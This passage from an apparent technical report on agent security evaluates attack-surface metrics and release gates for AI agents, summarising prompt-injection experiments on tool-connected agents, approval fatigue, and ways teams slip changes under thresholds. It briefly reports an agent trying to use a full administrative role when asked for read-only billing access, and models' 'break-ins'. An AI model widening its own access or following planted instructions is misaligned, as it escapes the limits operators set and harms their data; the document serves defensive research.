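| A data item's access rights indicate effort | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| A channel's protocol indicates damage | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| A data item's type indicates damage | 45% | 5% | 50% |

All the results except the last two were statistically significant. Administrators who rejected those two assumptions thought the damage depends on which methods later process the data, so they considered a file and a cookie equally attractive to an attacker. That objection applies even more to agents, because the harm a planted sentence can do depends on the agent's other tools. The survey is evidence that people who run servers find the model sensible, but it can't show that they are right. With 20 respondents, each answer also moves a percentage by five points.

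Manadhata and his co-authors then examined 110 Microsoft security bulletins from January 2004 to February 2006. A bulletin describes a flaw and what an attacker must use to exploit it, and rates the flaw's severity on a four-level scale. Many bulletins covered several flaws or rated one flaw differently for different versions of Windows, so the 110 bulletins produced 202 observations. All 202 involved a method, which was almost inevitable because a bulletin names the code that contains the flaw. A channel was involved in 170 and a data item in 108.

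A regression tested whether the model's attributes were associated with severity. Each extra point of privilege multiplied the odds of a higher severity rating by about 2.6, and each extra point of required access rights cut those odds by about 44%. Both results are in the expected direction and very unlikely to be due to chance.

But Microsoft rates a flaw by its impact and how hard it is to exploit, and privilege and access rights stand for those same qualities in the model. The regression therefore compares two judgements of much the same thing. The sample also contains only features with known flaws, and the researchers would have needed features without any to find out whether a larger attack surface leads to more flaws.

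Manadhata and Wing later looked at patches, reasoning that a security fix should usually lower the measurement. This approach has a similar limit, because every patch fixes a problem that someone had already found.

### Crash reports from Windows and Firefox

*Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (Theisen, Herzig and colleagues, 2015) uses crash data to estimate the attack surface of Windows 8. When a program crashes, it can send its maker a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running at the time. The paper counts any code that appears in these traces as part of the attack surface, on the theory that a crash shows where outside activity can put the system under stress. This method selected 48.4% of the binaries (compiled program files), which contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities.

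A random selection of 48.4% of the binaries would contain, on average, 48.4% of the vulnerabilities, so the method did about twice as well as chance. *Automated Attack Surface Approximation* (Theisen, 2015) reports a stronger result for Firefox, where 8.4% of the source files contained 72.1% of the known vulnerabilities, more than eight times the share expected by chance.

Theisen, Krishna and Williams (2015), in *Strengthening the Evidence that Attack Surfaces Can Be Approximated with Stack Traces*, describe the method as a way to help teams that can't review all their code choose where to look. It is less suited to measuring a proposed change, because crash reports arrive only after people have used the new version. Theisen and Williams, in *Advanced Metrics for Risk Based Attack Surface Approximation*, studied 24.5 million crashes of Windows 8, 8.1 and 10 and found that the attack surface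 measured this way changes over time.

It is also unclear how much of the success comes from the attack surface. Longer files have more code that can crash and more that can be wrong, so a team that reviewed its longest files might have found many of the same vulnerabilities.

### Random walks through two programs

Munaiah and Meneely (2016), in *Beyond the Attack Surface*, tested their metrics against code size. They studied 16 releases of FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, and seven releases of Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. They counted a function as vulnerable if developers later changed it to fix a security flaw. FFmpeg had 280 such functions and Wireshark had 1,705.

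Their metrics use the call graph, a map of which functions call which. Proximity is the average number of steps from a function to the points where data enters or leaves the program, or to functions that make dangerous system calls. Risky walk simulates an attacker who doesn't know the code. The attacker usually starts at an entry or exit point, moves from function to function at random, and sometimes gives up and starts again. A function's score is the probability of finding the attacker there, calculated with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages.

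Vulnerable functions were closer to the attack surface than other functions in 15 of the 16 FFmpeg releases and all seven Wireshark releases. The difference was mostly medium-sized in FFmpeg and large in Wireshark. Risky walk also distinguished the two groups in most releases, but the difference was mostly small.

Munaiah and Meneely then built a model that predicted vulnerable functions from three simple facts: a function's length, how many functions it calls and how many call it. They compared this model with one that also used the attack-surface metrics.

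| Program and model | Flagged functions that were vulnerable | Vulnerable functions that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg, size and calls only | 1.1% | 72% |
| FFmpeg, with attack-surface metrics | 1.6% | 55% |
| Wireshark, size and calls only | 2.5% | 53% |
| Wireshark, with attack-surface metrics | 3.3% | 60% |

The added metrics improved a combined score, which gives more weight to catching vulnerable functions than to avoiding false alarms, by 36% for FFmpeg and 27% for Wireshark. With them, a reviewer of FFmpeg would have to read about 64 flagged functions to find a vulnerable one, instead of about 88, but would miss more vulnerable functions. Picking at random would take about 149 functions. Most of the improvement over chance therefore comes from size and calls, and the attack surface metrics add a smaller amount. Munaiah and Meneely also tuned the random walk on these two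 programs, so it may perform worse on others.

They also found that the distances to entry points, exit points and dangerous functions were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.97 or more, so any one of them could replace all three. The counts for an agent's configuration won't necessarily be so closely correlated, so an operator may need more than one. For example, Change B adds four access pairs but no input-to-action paths, and a team can also add an outside source to an agent with little access.

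### Size, attention and definitions

Researchers can measure code size and control for it, but it is harder to control for how closely people have examined the code. A vulnerability enters the records only when someone finds and reports it, and people search harder in widely used products. Testers also tend to feed a program strange inputs from outside, so they may find flaws near entry points first. Some of the link between proximity and vulnerability could therefore reflect where people looked.

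Agents will have the same problem. Researchers can download and examine a popular public tool server, but a company's internal assistant may have worse flaws that nobody outside will ever report. A study that compared exposure with published flaws would partly measure how well known each system is.

The software studies also use different measures. Manadhata's attack surface consists of methods, channels and data items, Theisen's consists of code that appears in crashes, and Munaiah and Meneely measure distance from the edge of a program. *Attack surface definitions* (2018), a systematic review, found that 71% of the papers using the phrase neither defined it nor cited a definition. The definitions in the rest fell into six themes. Evidence for one definition supports another only indirectly, and a count of an agent's access pairs differs more from all of these definitions than they differ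 from each other.

### Verendel's objection

In *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel reviewed work from 1981 to 2008 on measuring security and concluded that it was still unclear whether most methods were valid. Researchers had rarely tested their methods against real data or compared them with other methods. Many had also borrowed assumptions from economics, reliability engineering and other fields without checking that they hold for attacks. For example, factory pumps may fail at a steady rate, but an attacker who finds one way in will use it again and tell others.

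One could answer that Verendel asks more of attack-surface metrics than they were meant to provide. Manadhata and colleagues recommended a smaller surface out of prudence, not because it indicates fewer flaws. That is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that the metrics predict attacks, and prudence alone is not enough to decide whether a change that adds four access pairs deserves more worry than one that adds three paths.

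The later studies provide more direct evidence. Theisen's group tested its measures against recorded vulnerabilities, as did Munaiah and Meneely, who also used a simple baseline. The results were modest but better than chance, and all of them concern flaws in code. Verendel's objection is weaker than it was in 2009, but it still applies in full to scores whose weights nobody has checked.

Removing one of an agent's access pairs prevents the harm that pair made possible, provided the record of the agent's reach is complete. This follows by construction, but showing that an agent with seven pairs is more dangerous than one with three, and by how much, requires data.

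### Experiments that vary an agent's exposure

A few experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to testing whether these measures predict attacks. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reports the largest effect, from tests that connected agents to several MCP servers, one of them under an attacker's control. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five, which looks like a steady rise with exposure.

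However, Maloyan and Namiot don't report a margin of error or the number of trials for each row. The figure for one server is also identical to their result for a different test, in which instructions arrived in a document or other resource, so that row may not involve the same attacks as the others. Each added server brings both new tools and new places for an attack to spread, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

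They also tested restricting the links between servers. When data could flow freely, attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time. Asking the user before each flow reduced this to 31.7%, and forbidding the flows reduced it to 8.7%. This supports counting paths as well as tools, because restricting the links caused the drop. But forbidding the flows reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 94.2% to 61.8%.

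Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-SafetyBench*, found a much smaller effect. They gave GPT-4.1 access to two, three and then four servers for financial analysis tasks, and attack success rose from 43.40% to 45.28% to 47.17%. They conclude that more servers increase the risk. But there were only 53 test cases, so these percentages correspond to 23, 24 and 25 successful attacks. In the same study, changing only the number of steps the agent could take moved attack success by nearly three points. With so few cases, the increase from adding servers can't be distinguished from noise.

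Adding tools can appear to make an agent safer. *SEAL* (2026) describes an attack tuned for an agent with three tools. The attack failed completely when the same model had 20 tools. After the researchers tuned it for larger sets of tools, it succeeded 66.67% of the time with 20 tools. The extra tools had only made the original attack a poor fit, and a real attacker can make the same adjustment.

Iyer and Babu also varied exposure while keeping the model the same, by hiding tools from an agent, but attacks on a hidden tool failed by design.

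### Stored approvals and 508 attacks

*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a proper test. Many agents ask the user before a risky action and remember the answer, so the next similar action goes ahead without a prompt. Approvals therefore build up as people use the agent. The researchers ran the same 508 attack cases against six models and varied only the number of earlier harmless tasks, from 0 to 64, that had left approvals behind.

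They divided a successful attack into three stages. First the model has to attempt the harmful action, then the system has to let it through without asking, and finally the action has to have the effect the attacker wanted. The probability of success is the product of the three stages' probabilities.

| Model | Attempts, no stored approvals | Attempts, after 64 tasks | Successful attacks, after 64 tasks |
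|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90.3% | 47.6% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8% | 36.2% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 15.4% | 11.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

With no stored approvals, no attack succeeded against any model, because the experiment counted any action that needed fresh approval as stopped. After 64 tasks, the system let through at least 98% of the harmful actions that the models attempted. The models didn't attempt such actions more often, and one attempted them much less often. For four of the six models, the damage increased because the configuration had changed.

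The breadth of each approval mattered as much as the number of approvals. When one approval covered every later use of a tool, attacks on the four vulnerable models succeeded 11.4% to 35.1% of the time. The success rate was 1.6% to 11.6% when an approval covered only a similar range of resources, and 1.2% to 3.9% when it covered only the exact resource. A system that tied each approval to the current task stopped every attack, but users had to approve the same action again for the next task.

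The starting point of zero somewhat exaggerates the effect, since real users sometimes click "approve" without reading. The experiment also varied only approvals. The assistant in the running example has no approval step, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of adding a tool to it or widening its credential.

Zhang and colleagues also measured exposure separately from attacks, so their results allow a rough test of prediction. For several commercial and open-source coding agents, they calculated the share of actions initially needing approval that would no longer need it after 64 ordinary tasks. The share was 100% for Goose, 84% for Gemini CLI and 12% for Codex. They then attacked these three agents in 55 realistic cases, with and without stored approvals. Stored approvals made attacks more successful in four of five categories on Goose and three of five on Gemini CLI,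 but made little difference on Codex.

The measure put the three agents in the right order, but with only three agents, this would happen by chance one time in six. Gemini CLI also ran a different model from the other two. Even so, few measures of exposure have been calculated from the configuration and compared with attacks on the same systems, as this one was.

### The chance of an attack and the damage it can do

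All six models in the table faced the same attacks with the same tools and approvals, so any measure of the configuration would give them the same score. Yet the attack success rate ranged from zero to 35%. A single prediction of "risk" can fail because the chance that an agent follows a planted instruction depends mostly on the model and the attack, while reach determines what can happen afterwards.

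For one attempt, the expected loss is roughly:

expected loss = chance of success × damage if it succeeds

Suppose the support team has already given its assistant email (Change A), and a hostile ticket makes it send out a document 5% of the time. The company then approves Change B, which gives the assistant access to payroll. The tickets and the model are the same, so the rate may well stay at 5%. But the attacker can now receive the payroll, whereas before, the most valuable document available was a help article.

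An experiment that recorded only the attack success rate would show no effect from Change B, although Change B may be the most harmful of the four changes. Success rates are therefore the wrong outcome for testing a count of access pairs. They suit a count of paths better, because a new path gives an attacker another opportunity. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) reports separately how often an attack succeeds and how far its effects spread. It rates the spread on a five-level scale that starts with "blocked". At the fourth level, the effects reach the agent's own container or sandbox but not the host computer.

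The division isn't exact, because a tool can also determine whether an attack is possible. For example, nobody could make the assistant email a document before it had access to email. A new tool may also draw the model off task or make misuse more likely, which would change an attack's chance of success in ways that a list of permissions can't show.

Other experiments show that an attack's chance of success also depends on factors the counts don't include. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) placed an instruction in the result of an agent's first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call. An inventory would record one untrusted input in every case, but the attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 12 of 20 trials at the first position, four at the second, two at the third and none after that. With 20 trials, the true rate at the first position could be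 anywhere from about 39% to 78%, but the drop across positions is too large to be random variation.

*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared five places where an attacker might intervene, using 750 tasks in food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. Overall, attacks succeeded between 25% and 60% of the time, depending on the agent. In the in-store tasks, instructions hidden in product descriptions and similar content worked on Gemini 3 Flash 14% of the time. Attacks on the same model through tool results or the agent's standing instructions could succeed more than 80% of the time. The attacks were not identical, so the channel can't explain the whole gap. Still, a measure that counts every untrusted input equally will miss some large differences in how often attacks succeed.

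*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) found that more capable models were often easier to exploit, because carrying out an attack also takes skill with tools. Attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time on average across the ten agents tested. Those models are now a year or more old, and any study of exposure will need to repeat its tests when the model changes.

### What the agent evidence leaves open

None of these experiments measures how much a range of ordinary configuration changes adds to an agent's reach or its untrusted input, then tests whether bigger additions lead to more harm. Zhang and colleagues come closest, with their experiment on stored approvals. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) lists recent related benchmarks, including GrantBox, which records how agents misuse privileges under attack, and Ajar, which records the privilege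 that a defence leaves open. Each of these two covers one side of the comparison, either harm or reach. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege.

Incidents outside experiments show that an agent's configuration can contribute to real harm. Zhang and colleagues cite problems in Gemini CLI, Codex and Meta's assistant Muse in which access granted earlier remained usable later. Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins identifies the unintended internet connection as a configuration fault. These cases don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many agents had the same configuration and had no incident. No public collection of incidents appears to record each agent's full configuration along with comparable agents that had no incident.

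Any measure taken before deployment is also limited in what it can predict. *PACE* gives the example of an email skill whose code always sends whatever text the model writes. A harmless version instructs the model to use a fixed template, while a malicious version instructs it to copy in a password. Both versions have the same code and interface, so a measure based only on these must give them the same score. The accompanying theorem shows that a check that can't tell a safe version from a leaking one can't soundly exempt either from supervision while it runs. Reading the instructions might help here, but an attacker can reword them.

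### Mistakes that a better study would have to avoid

A large experiment can still measure the wrong thing. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) re-examined their own study, which had tested four models with one, three or five tools, some with poisoned descriptions. Its 10,200 runs contained only 180 distinct requests, drawn from 15 tasks, and the models always gave the same answer when a request was repeated.

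The grading had a more serious flaw. The grading program could record a successful attack only if the run was labelled "poisoned", and it classified the same behaviour in a clean run as harmless. These rules guaranteed the study's apparent finding that attacks succeeded only under poisoned conditions. When Ahmed and Abbas graded the behaviour without the labels, 58 supposed attacks or attempted attacks turned out to be ordinary, authorised work. Three real leaks of protected data and one case of unauthorised forwarding remained.

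One proposed check is to keep the record of what the agent did, change only the label, and see whether the grade changes. If it does, the grade isn't measuring behaviour, which is enough reason to reject the grading rules. An unchanged grade doesn't prove that the rules are sensible.

The study's data couldn't show the effect of adding tools because the tasks changed along with the tools. The one-tool condition had one task, the three-tool condition had five, and the five-tool condition had nine. An agent with one tool also had no way to read a secret and send it somewhere.

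Grading itself needn't be an obstacle. In *Risky-Bench*, two models judged the same runs and disagreed on only 3.4% of them, and human reviewers corrected fewer than 5% of the judgements.

### A study that could settle it

A decisive study would compare pairs of configurations that differ by a single change, including changes on which the measures disagree. The measures disagree on several of the changes to the support assistant. The last row of the table is an added control, a calculator that can't reach any data.

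| Change | Tools | Access pairs | Input-to-action paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: add send_email | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B: widen the search credential | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| C: add fetch_web | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| D: add webhook_url to write_note | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Control: add a calculator | +1 | 0 | 0 |

If counting tools is enough to predict attacks, the calculator should be about as dangerous as email, and Change D should make no difference. If paths matter, Change D should give attackers a new way to succeed and the calculator should not. The researchers would learn much less from changes that raise every count together, because the result would fit any of the measures.

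The study could run like this:

1. Choose a varied set of changes and build each configuration before and after. Keep the model version, the standing instructions, the user's tasks and the names of existing tools the same.
2. Calculate every measure, including a plain count of tools, and publish the predictions and weights before running any attack.
3. Run the same attacks on both configurations, in random order. Then repeat the test with attacks tuned to each configuration, spending the same effort on each.
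4. Have graders who don't know the configuration record whether each attack succeeded and how much damage it did, on a scale fixed in advance.
5. Compare the predictions with the results, and check whether the more elaborate measures did better than the count of tools.

Keeping tool names the same matters because small edits to names and descriptions can change which tool a model picks. Publishing the weights early prevents anyone from choosing weights that happen to fit the results. The tuned attacks in step 3 guard against the false reassurance that *SEAL* exposed.

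*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) has part of this design. It records the faults that static inspection finds in a tool server and the success of attacks on that server, before and after developers harden it. It lacks a set of ordinary changes that expand what the agent can do.

### How many trials it would take

Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time before a change and 20% after it. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average, the number of trials needed for each configuration is:

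n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 10% and 20%, the study needs about 199 independent trials per configuration, or 398 for the pair. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take 686 per configuration. Detecting a difference as small as the one between two and four servers in Zong and colleagues' test would take about 2,700, compared with the 53 they had.

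The 199 trials in that result have to be independent. Running one attack 199 times mostly shows how that attack behaves. If each attack were run ten times and the repeated results had a correlation of 0.5, about 1,100 runs of 110 different attacks would be needed to provide as much information as 199 independent trials. Using the same attacks on both configurations helps reduce the number of runs needed, because researchers can compare each attack's results on one configuration with its results on the other.

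Comparing one pair of configurations would still show only whether one change mattered. Testing whether larger predicted increases go with larger real ones requires many changes, about 30 to detect a correlation of 0.5 between prediction and result. With two configurations per change and 199 trials per configuration, that comes to 11,940 trials for a single model. This is only slightly more than the number of runs in Ahmed and Abbas's original study, and a laboratory that can run agents automatically could do it. Showing that one measure predicts better than another would take more trials.

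A study of real deployments would be slower. If 1% of agents with low exposure and 2% of agents with high exposure had a serious incident in a year, researchers would need about 2,300 agents in each group to detect the difference. They would also have to match the agents by how much they are used and how closely they are monitored, because operators will record more incidents for a busy, closely monitored agent than for a rarely used, poorly monitored one with the same access. Operators would need to save each agent's configuration at regular intervals. If they reconstructed it only after an incident, the agents with incidents would have far more thorough records than the rest and might look more exposed for that reason alone.

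## Using the measure to approve or hold a release

The company with the support assistant has to decide whether to add email without waiting for such a study. It needs a release gate, which is a check that approves a change, blocks it or sends it to a person before it goes live. Some gates require more from the measure than others. A list of added access pairs can be correct even if nobody knows whether longer lists lead to more attacks.

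A gate also has to be able to stop the change. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate, which connects the decision to a point of enforcement, from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible. If an administrator can widen the search credential directly in the document system, rejecting Change B on a form does not prevent it. A simple test is to reject a harmless change and see whether it still goes live.

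### Three gate designs

Every design starts from the difference between the live configuration and the proposed one.

An any-addition gate then takes three steps:

1. List the access pairs, untrusted inputs and input-to-action paths that the change adds.
2. If the lists are empty, approve the change.
3. Otherwise, hold it until a person has approved every item.

Amazon's check for new access does this for permissions. The gate needs a correct difference and a complete record of the configuration, but no weights, score or evidence about attacks. The 645 approvals that SchemaCaps would have required suggest that the gate's main drawback is the number of changes it holds.

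A threshold gate holds fewer changes:

1. Convert the additions into a score with fixed weights.
2. Approve the change if the score is at or below a limit.
3. Hold it if the score is above the limit.

This gate needs a score that is usually higher for dangerous changes than for harmless ones, and a limit between the two groups' typical scores. The table shows how much the gate's result depends on which score is used. Both threshold columns use a limit of two, and the calculator is the harmless control from the proposed study.

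| Change | Any addition | More than two access pairs | More than two paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: add send_email | hold | approve | approve |
| B: widen the search credential | hold | hold | approve |
| C: add fetch_web | hold | approve | hold |
| D: add webhook_url | hold | approve | approve |
| Control: add a calculator | approve | approve | approve |

Meta uses a similar score for changes to ordinary code. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes models that estimate how likely a code change is to cause a severe fault for users. Meta's baseline model caught 18.7% of severe faults by holding the riskiest 5% of changes, 27.9% by holding 10%, and 84.6% by holding half. Holding a random 10% would catch about 10%. Risk scores also let the company relax blanket freezes. Meta (2025) reports that during a partner event in 2024 it released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would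 once have stopped, with "minimal production impact".

Meta could train its models because it knew which earlier changes had caused faults. Without a similar record for agents, teams have to set the threshold for holding a release largely by judgement.

A review-depth gate uses the measure only to decide how closely someone should look:

1. Sort the changes into groups by score or by type.
2. Give each group a level of review, from a short check by the agent's owner to a full security review.
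3. Approve each change only after the review for its group.

*The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) proposes three levels of human oversight for code that AI agents write. A change with wide effects that is hard to reverse needs a person's approval first, a moderate one can go ahead with a review afterwards, and a local one needs neither. For the support assistant, Changes A and B would probably need approval first, since the company can't recall an email or take back payroll information once a customer has seen it.

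A rough ordering is enough for this design, because a dangerous change with a low score still gets a short check. That protection disappears if the lowest-scoring changes get no review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that releases some code changes without human review. A change must pass checks based on fixed rules, a risk score and a language model's review. RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released about 331,000. Changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate for other changes. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so the rate should be lower even if the automated review adds nothing, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison isn't causal.

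There is better evidence that a score can direct reviewers' attention. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues report a randomised trial at Meta on more than 15,000 code changes, all from the riskiest 5%. In one group, the system assigned an extra reviewer and warned code authors who tried to release a change without resolving the risk. Code authors in that group abandoned 13% more changes and reviewers wrote 6% more comments, while processing time rose by only 0.45%. The trial measured how people reviewed the changes, and Paraspatki and colleagues caution that these effects may not lead to fewer incidents.

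### Four correct flags out of 43

Suppose a company's teams propose 200 configuration changes a month, of which 5 are dangerous. Its threshold gate catches 80% of the dangerous changes and flags 20% of the rest:

- correct flags: 0.80 × 5 = 4
- false alarms: 0.20 × 195 = 39

The gate raises 43 flags, and only 4 of them (9%) are right. The other 157 changes go live, including one dangerous one.

Most flags are false alarms because dangerous changes are rare. A flagged change is still nearly four times as likely to be dangerous as an average one, so the flags help reviewers decide what to review first. But they are a poor reason to block a change automatically, since 39 of the 43 blocked changes would be harmless. For half the flags to be correct, the gate could flag only 4 of the 195 harmless changes, or about 2%.

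The invented gate is also better than some real ones. The next table applies Meta's published rates for code to the same 200 changes. The last row uses a figure that Adams and colleagues give as an example of how Meta tunes its risk score.

| Gate | Flags | Dangerous changes caught | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented gate | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| Meta's 2024 baseline, holding 10% | 20 | 1.4 | 7% |
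| Meta's 2024 baseline, holding 50% | 100 | 4.2 | 4% |
| Example for Meta's later score, holding 10% | 20 | 3 | 15% |

If 120 of the 200 changes add some access, including all 5 dangerous ones, an any-addition gate would flag 120 changes, of which 5 (4%) would be dangerous. Which gate stops more harm then depends on how reliably reviewers recognise the dangerous changes among the flags. Suppose they recognise 90% of those flagged by the threshold gate, which flags 43 changes, and so stop 3.6 a month on average. With 120 flags to read, they would have to recognise at least 72% to stop as many.

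### Approval fatigue

Reviewers may well fall short of that. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

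In a more telling experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for making that check the default in its product, and the testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment. Even so, the drop in refusals within sessions is consistent with fatigue.

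Asking users for approval less often can let more excessive actions through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but about 60% of the excessive actions went ahead in the group with rules, compared with about 40% in the group that decided each time.

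Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules left the decision to a later prompt. When prompted, participants often said yes, and 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group had a person's approval. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation because there were so few prompts. People may have found the actions reasonable, even though nobody had requested them.

The prompt's content also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older research finding that few people read the permission screens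 that appear when they install an app, and that the effect of a warning depends strongly on its design.

All this evidence concerns prompts that appear while an agent works. But a release reviewer who gets 43 flags a month sees about two per working day, and isn't in the middle of another task. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may think harder about larger decisions, or plans may give them more to object to.

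A release gate can show reviewers what a change lets the agent reach. For Change B, a reviewer would learn much more from "can now read payroll" than from an edited line in a permissions file. The company can also test its reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally submitting a dangerous change that can't take effect. Past approvals are weak evidence that a type of change is safe, because reviewers may not have checked carefully. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

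### Twelve small changes

A threshold gate can also miss access that grows in small steps, and better reviewers can't fix this. Suppose the gate holds any change that adds more than 5 access pairs, and a team submits one change a month, each adding 4. Every change passes, and after a year the team has added 12 × 4 = 48 access pairs, taking the support assistant from 3 pairs to 51.

A limit on the number of paths each change can add would hold a release sooner in some cases. If each change adds one untrusted input and one consequential action, the assistant goes from 1 path to 4, then 9, then 16. The increases are 3, 5 and 7, so a limit of 5 would hold the third change. But if each change adds only an action, the number of paths rises by one each time and the limit is never exceeded.

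One remedy is for the gate to compare each proposal with a fixed baseline, the last configuration that a person reviewed as a whole, as well as with the live configuration. The first change is 4 pairs above the baseline and passes. The second brings the total to 8, so the gate holds it. If the reviewer then approves the entire configuration, it becomes the new baseline. Over the year, reviewers examine the assistant six times instead of never. The baseline must not move automatically after each approval, or the gate will go back to assessing each change alone. Reviewers still need the comparison with the live configuration to see what the latest change does.

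A cumulative budget works similarly. The company might allow each agent 20 new access pairs a quarter. Five changes that each add 4 pairs would use this up, and the next change would need approval, however small. RADAR offers a loose precedent: it caps the number of changes that each AI-driven source can release per day, at between 10 and 2,000, and requires a clean record over the previous 60 days. An agent's budget would have to limit the access that changes add rather than the number of changes.

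The company can also let unused access expire. If the assistant had used only 10 of its 51 pairs in the past 90 days, expiry would remove the other 41. The assistant would lose permissions it needs once a year, such as access to the annual accounts, and restoring them should count as an addition. Expiry would also preserve any access an attacker is already using, as would a policy tightened from past logs.

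### Getting under the limit

A threshold that delays people's work gives them a reason to get under it. In the trial at Meta, authors often reworked a flagged change until its score fell below the threshold, which spared them the extra reviewer. The share of changes that ended below the threshold rose by 9.56%. Paraspatki and colleagues treat this as an improvement, and some of it probably was, since rewriting risky code can make it safer. They also point out that the final score is a model's output rather than an observed outcome, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement was real.

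With configurations, getting under the limit can be easier than reducing the risk. A team that wants Change B under a limit of three access pairs could request two document stores this week and two the next. It could record the four new stores as one resource called "company documents", which turns +4 into +1. It could also request one very broad permission at the start, so that later changes add nothing, or give the new access to a second agent that the first one can call. None of this requires bad intent. A developer may, for example, honestly think of the document system as one resource.

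Splitting a change doesn't get it past a gate that holds any addition, because the gate holds every part. Splitting is also much less useful against a threshold when reach is measured from a fixed baseline. The best protection against under-declaring is to take permissions from the systems that enforce them, and to have someone outside the team keep the list of what counts as one resource. To catch access that has moved to a second agent, the gate has to calculate reach across all the agents that can influence each other.

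Reviewers should also look at a random sample of the changes that the gate didn't flag, since otherwise nobody learns what it misses. In the example with 200 changes, 157 pass unflagged each month and one of them is dangerous. A random sample of ten has a 6% chance of including it. If reviewers sample ten every month for a year, and the gate misses one dangerous change each month, they have about a 55% chance of sampling at least one of those misses.

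### Changes that never reach the gate

A release gate checks only the changes that someone submits. It misses tools that a supplier adds at run time and new document stores that an existing wildcard covers.

Users change configurations too. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, such as Python, and so allow almost anything. These rules would not appear in a company's release records.

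An agent can widen access itself. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check on the agent's actions stopped the attempt, which a release gate would not have detected.

The operator can require some of these changes to be submitted for approval, for example by having the host ignore new tools until someone approves them. For the rest, a program can measure the live configuration on a schedule and compare it with the last approved one. This would detect new tools, wider credentials, new stores and users' standing rules, provided the record covers them. A daily measurement detects a lasting change after half a day on average, and a weekly one after three and a half days. Neither would detect access that someone granted and withdrew between two measurements,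 or a tool whose behavior changed while its definition stayed the same.

An old version can also keep running after a release. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic updated its Research system, whose agents work on long tasks, by running the old and new versions side by side and gradually moving traffic to the new one. During such a transition, agents running the old version may still have a permission that the new one lacks, so the operator has to measure both versions.

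### Adding behavioural tests

A release gate also needs behavioural tests, which sample what the agent does, because exposure and the chance of a successful attack can change separately. A good result on either the exposure measure or the behavioural tests shouldn't offset a bad result on the other.

An agent can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. The operator sets a required pass rate, runs the agent many times on the same scenario and calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true pass rate in about 95% of such tests. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

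Suppose the requirement is 85% and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, or 90%. The interval extends from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. At the same success rate, 200 runs would raise the lower end to just above 85%, and the verdict would be a pass.

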